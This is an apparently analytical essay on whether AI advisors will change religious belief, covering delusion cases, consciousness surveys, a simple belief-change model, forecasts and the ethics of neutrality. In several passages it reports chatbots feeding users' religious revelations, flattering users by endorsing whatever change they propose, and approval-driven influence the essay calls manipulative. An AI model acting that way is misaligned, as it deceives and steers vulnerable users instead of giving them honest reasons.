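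Theta Noir could be a religion, an art project or a business, and its members may disagree about which. A person can pay for membership because they enjoy the ceremony, without believing MENA will ever exist. An earlier group, the Way of the Future, was more explicit in its aim to create and worship an AI god. According to UZH News, a robotics expert founded the group, which has since disbanded.

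Followers of another movement, Robotheism, believe that they have awakened a dormant god inside a chatbot. *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion column in the student newspaper The Link, attributes this belief to "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that involve chatbots. TechRadar warns against treating every such experience as an illness. Psychiatrists usually consider whether a person's community shares a belief before they call it a delusion, so a belief could look less like a symptom as the group that holds it grows.

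The column also mentions that chatbots give Robotheists the title "spark bearer", the same title ChatGPT gave the mechanic in Idaho. The phrase may have spread through social media, and chatbots may have picked it up from users. But one model could also give the same revelation privately to thousands of strangers at once, which no earlier prophet could do. Those people could then find each other online and take the similarity as proof. Such a movement would depend on a company's product, however, and an update could suddenly stop the chatbot from giving these revelations.

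Singler compares today's AI spirituality with Spiritualism, a movement built on contact with the dead and partly inspired by the telegraph. Spiritualism began with one family's reports of mysterious knocking in 1848, gained a very large following, and later shrank. The small size of AI-centred groups today is therefore weak evidence of how large they might become.

### How common these cases are

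A detailed case can show that an effect is possible and suggest how it works, but it can't show how many people experience it or whether religious belief rises or falls on average. The published collections are small. RAND analysed 43 cases of AI psychosis, some involving people who thought they were in contact with the universe or a higher power. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases, involving many kinds of belief. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed.

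These counts are too low, because most people never contact a support group and doctors don't always ask about chatbots. Company data cover far more people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate still held with 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be about 840,000 people.

Many of these people would have been ill anyway, since psychotic disorders affect several people in every thousand, and OpenAI did not say how many had religious delusions. But even if ChatGPT had caused every case, and every case involved religious delusions, a survey of 5,500 people would include only about four such cases. Delusions on this scale are a serious public health problem, but they would hardly change national figures on religion.

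### Whether machines can be conscious

AI could affect far more people's views on another metaphysical question, whether a machine can be conscious. Someone who has never thought about it may begin to wonder after a chatbot responds to their grief with apparent sympathy.

Surveys give very different impressions of how many people think today's AI is conscious. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of people in a 2024 study attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI had subjective experience. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among 582 AI researchers. The results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI is conscious may also choose a point slightly above zero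 on a scale of consciousness.

People who call a chatbot conscious may not believe it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes behind such statements, from pretence to delusion. Someone may say it to please an interviewer, to show loyalty to an online community, or because imagining a conscious companion makes a conversation more enjoyable. Others may treat a chatbot as conscious in case it can suffer.

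Belief that AI is sentient varies with the kind of AI people use. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, an AI companion app, gave their chatbot an average sentience rating of 5.4, compared with 2.1 among ChatGPT users. People who already think an AI can have feelings may be more likely to want one as a companion, so the difference doesn't show that using Replika changed their beliefs.

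The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence because they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of the same model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By the end, belief in AI consciousness was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale among those given the warmer versions, although most participants still thought AI was not truly conscious. The experiment compared warm AI with cold AI rather than with no AI, so the effect of simply using an ordinary chatbot could be smaller.

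A single conversation had no clear effect in a separate group. Kirk and colleagues concluded that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated contact. But they questioned this group a month after the conversation, and a brief effect could have faded by then.

Despite these results, the share of American adults who think some current AIs are sentient has barely changed. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports a figure of about 17% in November 2026, compared with 18% in 2021, a difference well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The share who thought AI had emotions rose between 2021 and 2023 but has since returned to its earlier level. Support for treating sentient AIs with respect fell from 75% to 64%.

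Warm chatbots may have persuaded some people while others became more sceptical as they learned how the technology works or came to see it as a threat. Each survey sampled different people, so opposing changes could cancel out without being detected. Still, the surveys show no lasting rise in this belief over five years of rapidly growing AI use, even though the belief is about AI itself.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate of the chance that an AI would have subjective experience was 5% for 2024 and 60% by 2100. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that a machine could be conscious without a living body, although they doubt that ChatGPT is.

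Accepting that a machine could be conscious could affect religious belief in either direction. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and had a soul, and said that his religious beliefs had shaped his view. Someone else might decide that if a computer can think and feel without a soul, perhaps people can too.

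## What the evidence implies for the size and direction of a shift

Nobody has measured how many people AI advisors lead into or out of religious belief each year. Simple arithmetic can still show how often it would have to happen before a whole country changed. The formula below is an illustration, not an established result:

yearly change in the share of believers = *a* × *q* × (*p<sub>in</sub>* × (1 − *b*) − *p<sub>out</sub>* × *b*)

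Here *a* is the share of adults who use AI advisors, *q* is the share of those users who discuss religion seriously with one, and *b* is the share of people who believe. Among people who have such discussions, *p<sub>in</sub>* is the chance that AI leads an unbeliever to believe within a year, and *p<sub>out</sub>* is the chance that it leads a believer to stop.

Suppose that 60% of adults use AI advisors, 20% of those users discuss religion with them, and 70% of people are believers. Suppose also that, over a year, a believer who has these discussions has a 1% chance of losing their belief, and a nonbeliever who has them has a 1% chance of gaining one. Out of 100,000 adults, 12,000 discuss religion with an AI, of whom 8,400 are believers and 3,600 are not. Over the year, 84 people lose their belief and 36 gain one. That leaves 48 fewer believers, which lowers the share of adults who believe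 by about 0.05 percentage points.

Belief falls in this example because believers outnumber unbelievers, even though AI is just as likely to convert an unbeliever as to lead a believer to stop believing. Belief would hold steady only if *p<sub>in</sub>* were 2.3 times *p<sub>out</sub>*. In Britain, where about half of adults identify with a religion, equal chances would change almost nothing. In a country where 95% believe, the same equal chances would lower belief by about 0.11 points a year, if as many people there used AI.

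### How realistic the numbers are

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* found that just under half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, so 60% is a guess about the near future. It may not be far off, since the share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The figure for *q* is less certain. About a third of practising Christians told Barna that they had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month. If practising Christians are a quarter of American adults, this group would make up about 14% of AI users once 60% of adults use AI. Other believers and curious unbelievers could bring the total to 20%. But 20% is probably too high, because Barna used an online quota sample and its figure may include people who only looked up a verse rather than having a serious discussion.

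Believers may also ask more than unbelievers do. In Barna's survey, 44% of practising Christians used AI often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. Suppose 25% of believing users discuss religion with an AI but only about 8% of unbelieving users do. The average is still 20%, but if those in each group who ask are equally likely to switch, the yearly loss nearly doubles, to 0.09 points. But the believers who ask most may be the firmest in their belief, which would lower *p<sub>out</sub>*.

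The best guide to the two chances is how often people change religion for any reason. Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022) estimates that 31% of Americans who grew up Christian leave religion between the ages of 15 and 29, and that 21% of those who grew up without a religion become Christian. Over fifteen years, those totals correspond to a constant chance of about 2.4% a year of leaving and 1.6% a year of joining. Another 7% leave between 30 and 65, or about 0.2% a year.

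A 1% yearly chance that AI leads a believer out would therefore be five times the rate at which older Christians leave for all reasons combined. A 3% chance would exceed even the rate among the young. Pew's estimates do miss people who left and came back, and people who discuss religion with an AI may be readier to change than most. Even so, both values look high for the average adult. The last row of this table uses more modest ones, about a fifth of the all-cause rates for young people:

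| Yearly chance of gaining belief | Yearly chance of losing it | Change in a year | Change in ten years | Share the model tends towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −0.05 points | −0.5 points | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | −0.22 points | −2.1 points | 25% |
| 3% | 1% | +0.02 points | +0.2 points | 75% |
| 0.3% | 0.5% | −0.03 points | −0.3 points | 38% |

For a sense of scale, the religiously unaffiliated share of American adults grew by about 0.9 points a year between 2007 and 2021, though this measures affiliation rather than belief. The shift in the first row is about a twentieth of that pace, and the shift in the second is about a quarter. For AI alone to match that pace with *p<sub>in</sub>* at 1%, it would have to lead 11% or 12% of the believers who discuss religion with it away from belief every year.

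The last column is the share at which gains and losses would balance, *p<sub>in</sub>* ÷ (*p<sub>in</sub>* + *p<sub>out</sub>*). With both chances at 1%, the population would need almost 300 years to get halfway to that share. Long-run predictions from simple models also depend heavily on their assumptions. *A mathematical model of social group competition* (2010), by Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, explained the growth of non-affiliation in 85 regions with a single number, the perceived usefulness of belonging to a religion. *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011) made that usefulness depend on the size of the group. The revised model also fit the data well but predicted a qualitatively different future.

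### Children, friends and jobs

The formula counts only adults who discuss religion with an AI. It omits people who ask about grief or a failing marriage and get an answer that doesn't mention religion. This group is much larger, so a much weaker influence on it could matter as much. If such answers led 0.1% of the remaining believing users to stop believing each year, the national share of believers would fall by another 0.03 percentage points.

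It also omits children. Pew's projection team found that about 85% of American teenagers share their mother's religious identity, so most religious identity is in place before adulthood. AI could weaken parents' influence if teenagers took their questions to a chatbot instead, or strengthen it if parents used one to explain their faith better. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that among people raised in a religion, 82% of those from highly religious homes had kept it, compared with 47% of those from the least religious homes. Suppose AI made every new generation five points less religious. New adults replace a little over 1% of the adult population each year, so the national figure would fall by about 0.06 points annually, slightly more than in the first example, and would keep falling for decades.

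People also influence each other, which can amplify an AI's bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a network in which an AI had a small bias in favour of abortion, and average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias. The shift was strongest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Americans are less evenly divided on religion, at roughly 70 to 30, but even a threefold multiplier would turn a shift of 0.05 points a year into 0.15.

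Congregations may be more open to AI influence than they look. In another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), neutral AI systems had the least influence overall, but more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, possibly because like-minded people keep reinforcing whatever opinion reaches them. If so, one member's new reading of Genesis could spread through a Bible study group faster than through an office. But both results come from simulations, and real congregations have pastors and creeds that bring members back to established beliefs.

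Indirect effects through work and security could be bigger than all of these. Jackson and colleagues associated industrial robots with a decline of about 3% per decade, roughly six times the loss in the first example, and a decline of this kind would include people who never consult an AI. However, their evidence that robots caused the decline is weak. Pew's projection team lists worsening economic conditions and armed conflict among the events that sometimes set off sudden religious change, but doesn't try to model them.

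### Why an average shift is not a count of converts

Persuasion experiments usually report the change in the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100, which can't be used directly as *p<sub>in</sub>* or *p<sub>out</sub>* in the formula. Suppose 100 people rate their belief in God on such a scale, anyone above 50 counts as a believer, and an AI lowers every rating by 5 points. Only those who started between 51 and 55 stop being believers. If three people started in that range, the share of believers drops by 3 percentage points, and if twenty did, it drops by 20. If everyone started near 10 or near 90, it doesn't change.

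The same average can also result from a few people losing their faith completely. If five people fell from 100 to 0 and the other 95 didn't change, the average would fall by 5 points.

Where most people are firm believers, an average shift will therefore produce few unbelievers at first. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 200 simulated people talked for 50 rounds with 80 AI agents that argued against the majority's view. Many people changed sides on capitalism, where the initial consensus was weak, but on feminism, where it was strong, supporters became uncommitted rather than opposed. The result is only suggestive because the people were simulated, but a devout country might respond similarly, with more people unsure about God and hardly any new atheists. A survey question about religious affiliation would miss most of that change.

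Countries with many nominal believers are probably more sensitive to the influence of AI advisors. Someone who ticks "Christian" out of habit and rates their belief at 52 out of 100 needs only a slight push to shift in either direction, and may not notice it.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

Random sampling also limits what anyone could observe. If two simple random surveys each question *n* people, and a share *b* of them are religious, the difference between the surveys has a margin of error of

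1.96 × √(2 × *b* × (1 − *b*) ÷ *n*)

With 10,000 people in each survey, the threshold is 1.4 points when *b* is 50% and 1.3 points when it is 70%. Smaller observed changes look like noise. A real change of 1.4 points would pass the test only about half the time. The real change would need to be about 2 points for pollsters to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Real surveys are less precise than this because some groups answer less often and pollsters have to weight the replies to compensate. The survey of 8,937 adults that Alper and colleagues used had a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference between two such surveys has a margin of 2 points. Even two surveys as large as Pew's study of 36,908 people could not detect a change much below 1.1 points. A loss of 0.05 points a year would take more than twenty years to reach that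 size, and a loss of 0.2 points a year would take about five.

### Secular drift

David Wingate, who led the audit of how often models mention religion, expects faith to weaken if AI companies make secular answers the default. This could happen without anyone arguing against God. In Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026), he says people ask about grief, love and loss, "and often AI does not bring religion into those conversations." A believer who gets used to handling troubles without prayer may eventually see little need for religion.

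Many people already leave their religion in a similar way. Among Americans who had left their childhood religion, Alper and colleagues found that 38% called gradual drifting an extremely or very important reason, and the same share said the religion wasn't important in their life. More of them, 46%, said they had stopped believing its teachings, so direct answers about doctrine could matter as well. People don't always remember accurately why they left, and a slow loss of interest may look like a reasoned decision afterwards.

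The audits support only the first step of Wingate's argument, that the answers are secular. They don't show that the answers change anyone's beliefs, and the weak effect of covert political arguments on voters is a reason to doubt that they do.

If the drift is real, it should affect prayer before it affects affiliation. Believers who take their personal troubles to an AI would begin to pray less than similar believers who don't, while still calling themselves Christian or Muslim. This would most likely happen among the young.

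### Revival

Other writers expect AI to make people more religious. In *Will AI Save Religion?*, Colby applies the economic idea of comparative advantage, that people concentrate on what they do relatively well. He argues that as machines overtake human reasoning, people will value feeling, intuition and spiritual experience more, and that this shift will be strongest among the educated elites whose status depends on being clever. First Things' *AI as Liberation* predicts that people freed from spreadsheets will turn to deeper questions, and expresses hope for "a new great awakening".

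Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, expects people to want real relationships with each other and with God as more of life moves online. Andrew Davison of Oxford University thinks that pastoral work will be among the jobs least threatened by AI. Many priests spend more time on rituals than on giving advice, and few believers want a chatbot to baptize a child or bury a parent. This is a better argument that religion will keep its clergy than that it will gain believers, because priests can still be needed for funerals while their congregations shrink.

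The most relevant evidence is the high church attendance of the youngest American adults and the weaker response of temple visitors to robot preachers. Neither shows that AI leads people to attend church. Colby's own example of comparative advantage is that calculators led people to stop learning long division, which doesn't suggest that AI would make people more religious. People who miss human company can also join a choir or a running club instead of a church.

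Young adults in Britain became less Christian during the years when AI advisors spread. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* draws on a government survey that reaches more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter. The share of people aged 18 to 34 who identified as Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

Conversions would be the best early sign of a revival. Former Christians far outnumber converts among young Americans, and a revival should narrow that gap well before it raises the national average. Only random samples would be convincing, because opt-in polls can be unreliable. In one British opt-in poll, belief in God among 18-to-24-year-olds rose from 16% in 2021 to 45% in January 2025. In an American test of opt-in polls, 12% of young respondents claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine. The political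 scientist Sean Westwood has since shown that language models can fill in these surveys under invented identities and pass the usual fraud checks, so AI could make the polls show a revival that never happened.

### Personal belief and weaker clergy

Believers could come to rely less on religious leaders even if the number of believers stays the same. David DeSteno, a psychologist who worked with Zheng and colleagues on their studies of moral advice, argues in the Washington Post that AI threatens the authority of traditional religious bodies. DeSteno (2026) reports in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* that the link between religiosity and openness to AI's moral advice remained after the researchers adjusted for how readily people seek such advice from any source. A general habit of seeking guidance therefore can't fully explain the link.

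In Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025), the French political scientist François Mabille describes a similar change. He thinks believers now rely on software for some of the interpretation that religious experts used to provide. He expects authority to become more personal and more widely scattered, but he doesn't expect religion to end.

The columnist Ross Douthat suggests that AI may leave many people less certain about metaphysics, neither clearly atheist nor clearly devout. He has noticed something like this in Silicon Valley, where people who profess materialism experiment with Buddhist ideas or consult Catholic priests. These people build the technology and are not typical of the population. But religiously unaffiliated people are already receptive to belief without institutions. In the survey by Alper and colleagues, 54% of them said that an extremely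 or very important reason they have no religion is that they don't need one to be spiritual, and about half cited a dislike of religious organizations or a distrust of religious leaders.

The evidence is strongest for this outcome, because it requires only that people ask an AI what they would once have asked a pastor. A third of practising Christians consulted AI about faith in a single month, so some of that has probably happened. The main objection is that many of these questions would never have reached a pastor. Someone who wonders at midnight what a parable means might otherwise have looked in a study Bible or forgotten about it, and a good answer could give them something to discuss at church.

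Researchers could look for believers who attend services as often as before but talk to clergy less about doctrine and personal problems. Few surveys ask about this regularly, so researchers would have to start asking soon to get a baseline.

### Separate AIs for separate faiths

Religions could also split into smaller groups. In an essay excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that printing eventually divided Christianity into many branches, and he thinks AI is likely to do the same to today's religions. He also suspects that worship will become more emotional and charismatic. In Marginal Revolution's *Can AI help us find God?* (2026), he explains that an AI can write a sermon but probably can't deliver it in a way that moves people to do good works, so churches will compete on what only humans can provide.

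AI systems built for one faith could deepen such divisions. Mabille calls each of them a "digital council" because its developers settle points of doctrine when they choose the texts, as bishops once did at church councils. The Diyanet, Turkey's religious authority, has a chatbot that reproduces its official version of Sunni Islam. If Shia Muslims, Turkish Sunnis and Indonesian Sunnis each consult a different system for twenty years, they may come to disagree about more than they do now. But opinion within each group could become more uniform. Mabille worries about this too, since a state can use its system to impose a single interpretation.

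*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to expect convergence instead. In its simulations, an AI learned from a group's beliefs and then advised the same group. The group's views narrowed on all four topics, and its members became more confident. If billions of people share a few general-purpose advisors, their ideas about religion might also grow more alike. The simulations were far simpler than real life, but they fit the present market better than Cowen's comparison does, because people seem to take most religious questions to general-purpose systems.

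Fragmentation would become more likely if believers began to take most of their questions to systems built for their own faith. A later and stronger sign would be doctrinal differences between members of the same church who use rival systems, if those differences went beyond the ones that led them to choose different systems.

### No detectable effect

AI may also change many individual lives without visibly changing national figures. Some people would gain faith and others would lose it, families and congregations would undo many of the changes, and the remaining net change would be smaller than a survey's margin of error.

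The record so far is consistent with this. In Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*, 28% of American adults had no religion in the first half of 2026. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) also found 28% in 2025, in a random sample of 40,000 people, with little change from the year before. There is no obvious shift among the young either. Pew Research Center reports that 55% of Americans born between 1995 and 2002 identified with a religion in 2025, compared with 57% in 2020. In a separate survey of how people spend their time, 11% of those born between 1995 and 2003 said in 2021 that they had attended a service the previous Sunday, and 10% said so in 2024.

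These figures make a large effect unlikely, unless something else cancelled it out. A smaller effect is still possible, because a loss of 0.2 points a year since late 2022 would add up to less than one point.

The figures could also stop being stable for reasons unrelated to AI. Ryan Burge, who studies American religion at Washington University in St. Louis, told the National Catholic Reporter that the plateau is "the calm before the storm", and that generational change will restart the decline. A fall in 2030 could be attributed to AI only if it were larger than generational change could explain. The best early evidence that AI has no effect would come from a study that followed thousands of people for several years and found the same religious change among heavy and light users of AI.

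### Published forecasts

No published forecast seems to isolate the effect of AI advisors on religion. The most detailed American projections predate ChatGPT. Pew Research Center started from a population that was 64% Christian and 30% unaffiliated in 2020, and worked out what four assumptions about religious switching, a person's move from one religious identity to another or to none, would mean by 2070:

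| Assumption about switching | Christian in 2070 | Unaffiliated in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their present religion | 54% | 34% |
| Young people switch at recent rates | 46% | 41% |
| More young Christians leave, up to a limit | 39% | 48% |
| More young Christians leave, with no limit | 35% | 52% |

Pew's researchers present these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and include none in which more people become Christian. They thought the third row fitted recent patterns best, although the plateau since then looks more like the second. The table also suggests that any effect AI had through young people would change the population slowly. If departures accelerated without limit, the Christian share after fifty years would be 11 points lower than if recent rates continued, a difference of about 0.2 points a year.

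Forecasters expect little change worldwide. The 117 people who answered Metaculus' *What percent of the global population will identify as "religiously unaffiliated"* (2018), a question on a public forecasting site, predicted a share of 21.2% in 2050. Israelsen and colleagues cite an estimate that 75.8% of the world's people now have a religion, which leaves about 24% without one. The forecast therefore implies a slight fall, presumably because religious families have more children, but the forecasters' range of 16.7% to 26.4% includes 24%. When the question opened, the usual estimate of the unaffiliated share was only about 16%, and demographers had projected a fall to 13%, so some forecasts may have started from too low a figure.

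Australia will provide an earlier test. In Metaculus' *Will 'No Religion' responses represent at least 50% of the Australian population* (2022), 25 forecasters gave a 40% chance that at least half of Australians would report no religion in the 2026 census. About 39% did in 2021, so reaching half would take a rise of 11 points in five years. In Metaculus' *Will the Australian Census of 2021 show at least 50% not religious?* (2021), forecasters gave the same result a 13% chance for 2021, and it didn't happen. A census is meant to count everybody, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it won't show whether AI contributed to the change.

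### Rough probabilities

The evidence supports only rough guesses about the United States over the next ten years. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the direct influence of AI advisors changes the share of adults with a religion by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. A larger change would require AI to change people's religion about as often as everything else in young people's lives combined, or to have large additional effects through friends, parents and secular advice on personal problems. Those routes are poorly understood and the technology is changing quickly, so 80% seems more sensible than 95%.

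The remaining 20% splits into about 15% for a fall and 5% for a rise. A fall is easier to produce because believers are the majority and most models rarely suggest religion to people who haven't mentioned it. To raise belief by 2 points in ten years, AI would have to convert about 7% of the unbelievers who discuss religion with it each year, even if it led away only 0.5% of the believers. People who want to be converted could raise the conversion rate, since most models tend to support the change a user proposes, but such people are presumably a small minority.

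Clergy could lose influence, and faiths could come to use separate AIs, alongside any of these results, so the probabilities of these two developments don't belong in the same total. There is perhaps a 60% chance that American believers will take noticeably fewer questions to clergy because of AI, which is cheap and private and which many believers already trust. The chance that most religious questions in any large American faith will go to systems built for that faith is lower, perhaps 15%, because people tend to ask whichever advisor they already use. That chance may be higher in countries where the state runs or favours a religious system.

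All of these guesses exclude indirect effects. If AI causes mass unemployment within the decade, or makes most people much richer, the effect on religion could easily be larger than the effect of anything AI advisors tell their users about God. The evidence for the security theory is too mixed to quantify that indirect effect.

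## Whether a shift in belief would be an alignment failure

AI advisors will probably have a small direct effect on religion, but the size of the effect doesn't determine whether it would be wrong. It would be objectionable for a company to secretly train its chatbot to talk people out of Islam, even if the chatbot persuaded almost nobody. But if a million people stopped believing that the Earth is 6,000 years old because an AI advisor had explained how geologists date rocks, many observers would call it education.

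Alignment means making AI systems act on the intentions and values they ought to serve, and people disagree about whose those are. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to leave religion out of advice on grief, but a Catholic widow would have liked it to suggest having a Mass said for her husband. If the chatbot recommends only a therapist and a support group, it does what the company wants but disappoints the widow. To judge whether this is an alignment failure, we need a standard for how an advisor should treat religion. Most people propose neutrality, but they mean different things by it.

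### Five meanings of neutrality

Neutrality could mean silence, so that the advisor leaves religion out of its answers and declines to discuss it. It could mean equal warmth, which is responding as kindly to someone who is leaving a faith as to someone who is joining it, whichever faith it is. An advisor could also present each view in proportion to its following, give users the kind of answer they expect, or follow the evidence wherever it leads. These standards recommend different answers in three test cases:

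| | "Is there a God?" | "How old is the universe?" | A teenager in a devout family has doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Declines to answer | 13.8 billion years, with nothing about creation | Discusses stress and family but not faith |
| Equal warmth | Gives no guidance on the answer | Gives no guidance on the answer | Supports staying and leaving equally |
| Proportion to following | Mostly yes, if the whole world counts | Depends on whether the public counts or only cosmologists | Depends on whether the family's community counts or the whole world |
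| User's expectation | Yes for a believer, no for an atheist | About 6,000 years for some creationists | Unclear, and the parents expect something else |
| Evidence | No agreed answer | 13.8 billion years | Frank about history and science, undecided about God |

An AI advisor that refuses to discuss God treats the subject as unfit for serious conversation, which would annoy many atheists as well as believers. If it instead presents views according to how many people hold them, someone has to decide which people to count. About three-quarters of the world's people have a religion, but in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about two-thirds accepted or leaned toward atheism and about a fifth toward theism. In their 2009 survey, however, most specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up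 the subject.

The evidence on the age of the universe is clear, but some of the other standards conflict with stating it plainly. Gallup found in 2024 that 37% of Americans thought God had created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. The question was about humans, not the universe, but an advisor that divided its answer according to public opinion would presumably have to give a young universe a good deal of space. Even stating the universe's age without comment has unequal effects, because it contradicts what a young-earth creationist reads in Genesis, while most Catholics see it as only a fact of astronomy.

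The hardest case is a teenager, such as a 15-year-old who writes that she no longer believes and is afraid to tell her parents. An advisor that avoided religion couldn't help with her problem. Equal warmth toward belief and unbelief might look fair to a secular reader, but her parents would see a stranger telling their daughter that she may leave the faith. Accurate answers to her questions about scripture could start a serious conflict with her parents, on whom she depends.

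The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but also requires states to respect parents' right to guide them in a way that fits the child's growing capacities. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Justice William O. Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children what they wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child could make when grown. An advisor that followed Feinberg would put the girl's safety first, answer her questions honestly, and avoid hurrying her toward either decision. This seems the best approach available, though some devout parents reject the view of childhood it rests on.

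An advisor can avoid some of the conflicts by asking a question. In advice on grief, an advisor that never mentioned religion would disappoint the many people who expect it, and one that always did would surprise the rest. Asking whether the person had a faith to draw on would disappoint and surprise fewer people, and it takes only one sentence. According to Axios, the researchers who measured how often models mention religion want something similar, which they call calibration. It means recognizing when religious resources are relevant without assuming the user wants them. Asking doesn't help with the age of the universe, though, because the answer doesn't depend on the user's faith.

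### Information and steering

The argument that a shift would be neutral compares AI advisors to libraries. A library that lends books by both David Hume and Thomas Aquinas does nothing wrong if some readers lose their faith and others find one. People change their minds when they learn things, and an adult who asks a question is entitled to the answer.

This is convincing for people who ask about religion. It doesn't cover a man who asks how to cope with his brother's death and gets an answer that doesn't mention religion, because he receives no information about religion to weigh. The comparison also makes the advisor look more passive than it is. A library reader can see Aquinas on the shelf beside Hume, but an AI advisor chooses what to include in a few paragraphs, and the user never learns what it left out.

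Harmless changes in individual belief can add up to a result that nobody wanted, even if the total must be legitimate whenever each change is. Robert Nozick made a similar argument for legitimacy about wealth in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. A minority language can die out because each family sensibly teaches its children the language that will get them jobs. A small religion could disappear in much the same way, with every member free to stay. People can regret such a loss and even try to prevent it without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

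The last step of the argument is that preventing a shift would itself be steering. To keep belief in God at 70%, a company would have to track its users' religion and push those drifting away back toward belief, which would be far more intrusive than letting them drift. This is a good objection to setting a target for belief, but a company can correct a slant without one. If an encyclopedia had left out Sikhism, its editors could add an article on it without trying to increase the number of Sikhs.

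The levels of belief that existed before ChatGPT also deserve no special protection. Conquest, missionary work, state churches and Soviet campaigns against religion all helped to produce them. A rule that AI must leave those levels unchanged would mostly protect the views that earlier campaigns had spread.

### A few defaults for billions of people

The argument for concern begins with the fact that a handful of companies decide how AI advisors answer people in nearly every country. A choice made for convenience in California may affect how a family in Lagos or Jakarta thinks about death. School boards and national broadcasters also influence millions of people, but voters can remove a school board, and a national broadcaster usually answers to a regulator in the country it serves. A Nigerian parent has no comparable power over OpenAI beyond cancelling a subscription.

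Users also don't notice or agree to this influence. Consent can't be a requirement for every influence on belief, since nobody consents to their mother tongue or their parents' religion. But people generally know if their parents are Baptists and can allow for it, while users can't allow for a tendency they can't see. Omissions are especially hard to see. Publishing audit results would help even if companies changed nothing else.

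The concern about correlated errors is partly mathematical. Suppose a population divides its questions equally among *n* advisors, and each advisor has a slant that would shift its users' average belief by a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*. If the correlation between any two advisors' slants is *ρ*, the shift in the whole population has a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

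If *s* is 2 points, a thousand village priests with unrelated slants would typically shift the population's average by only 0.06 points, because their slants would mostly cancel out. Five AI systems whose slants had a correlation of 0.8 would typically shift it by 1.8 points. Gerrit Gong of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints makes the same complaint in National Catholic Reporter, warning that AI "amplifies and compounds religious bias at scale".

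Correlated influence on religion is very old. A thousand priests who attended the same few seminaries and taught the same catechism are hardly independent. A general-purpose AI advisor is new in that its slant reaches Muslims, Hindus and atheists at once, whereas the priests' errors reached only members of their own church.

It is also unclear how strongly the slants are correlated. Nearly all the models in the omission study rarely brought up religion, but The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* found that 2025 models differed widely in their answers about Christianity. DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity broadly guided readers toward the faith; Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Llama model guided them away; and GPT 4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated different religions roughly equally. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organization, ranked DeepSeek R1 first, so it was rewarding agreement with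 its own beliefs rather than equal treatment, though evangelicals might reply that following the evidence leads to Christianity.

### Manipulation and autonomy

The secular default is manipulative on some philosophers' accounts of manipulation but not on others. Robert Noggle argued in a 1996 article that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks right for them. This requires an intention, and the researchers who measured the default suspect nobody planned it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum put more weight on concealment in a 2019 article on online manipulation, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The secular default is hard to notice, but it doesn't obviously exploit a weakness.

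Michael Klenk's account fits AI better. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants an effect but doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. A chatbot trained to win users' approval could be manipulative in this sense without anyone intending to deceive. RAND points out that companies have strong financial incentives to make chatbots steadily more appealing. If a chatbot praises a wavering Methodist's plan to become a Buddhist because users like praise, it would have praised the opposite plan too, and it has given him no reason to convert.

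An advisor can reduce a user's autonomy without manipulating them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person needs adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Religion remains an option for users whose advisor never mentions prayer, but people can hardly choose an option they have never considered. Someone raised without religion, for example, may not think of visiting a mosque after a divorce. On Raz's account, an advisor therefore has a reason to mention religion as one possibility among others, and the same reason to tell a devout user about secular counselling.

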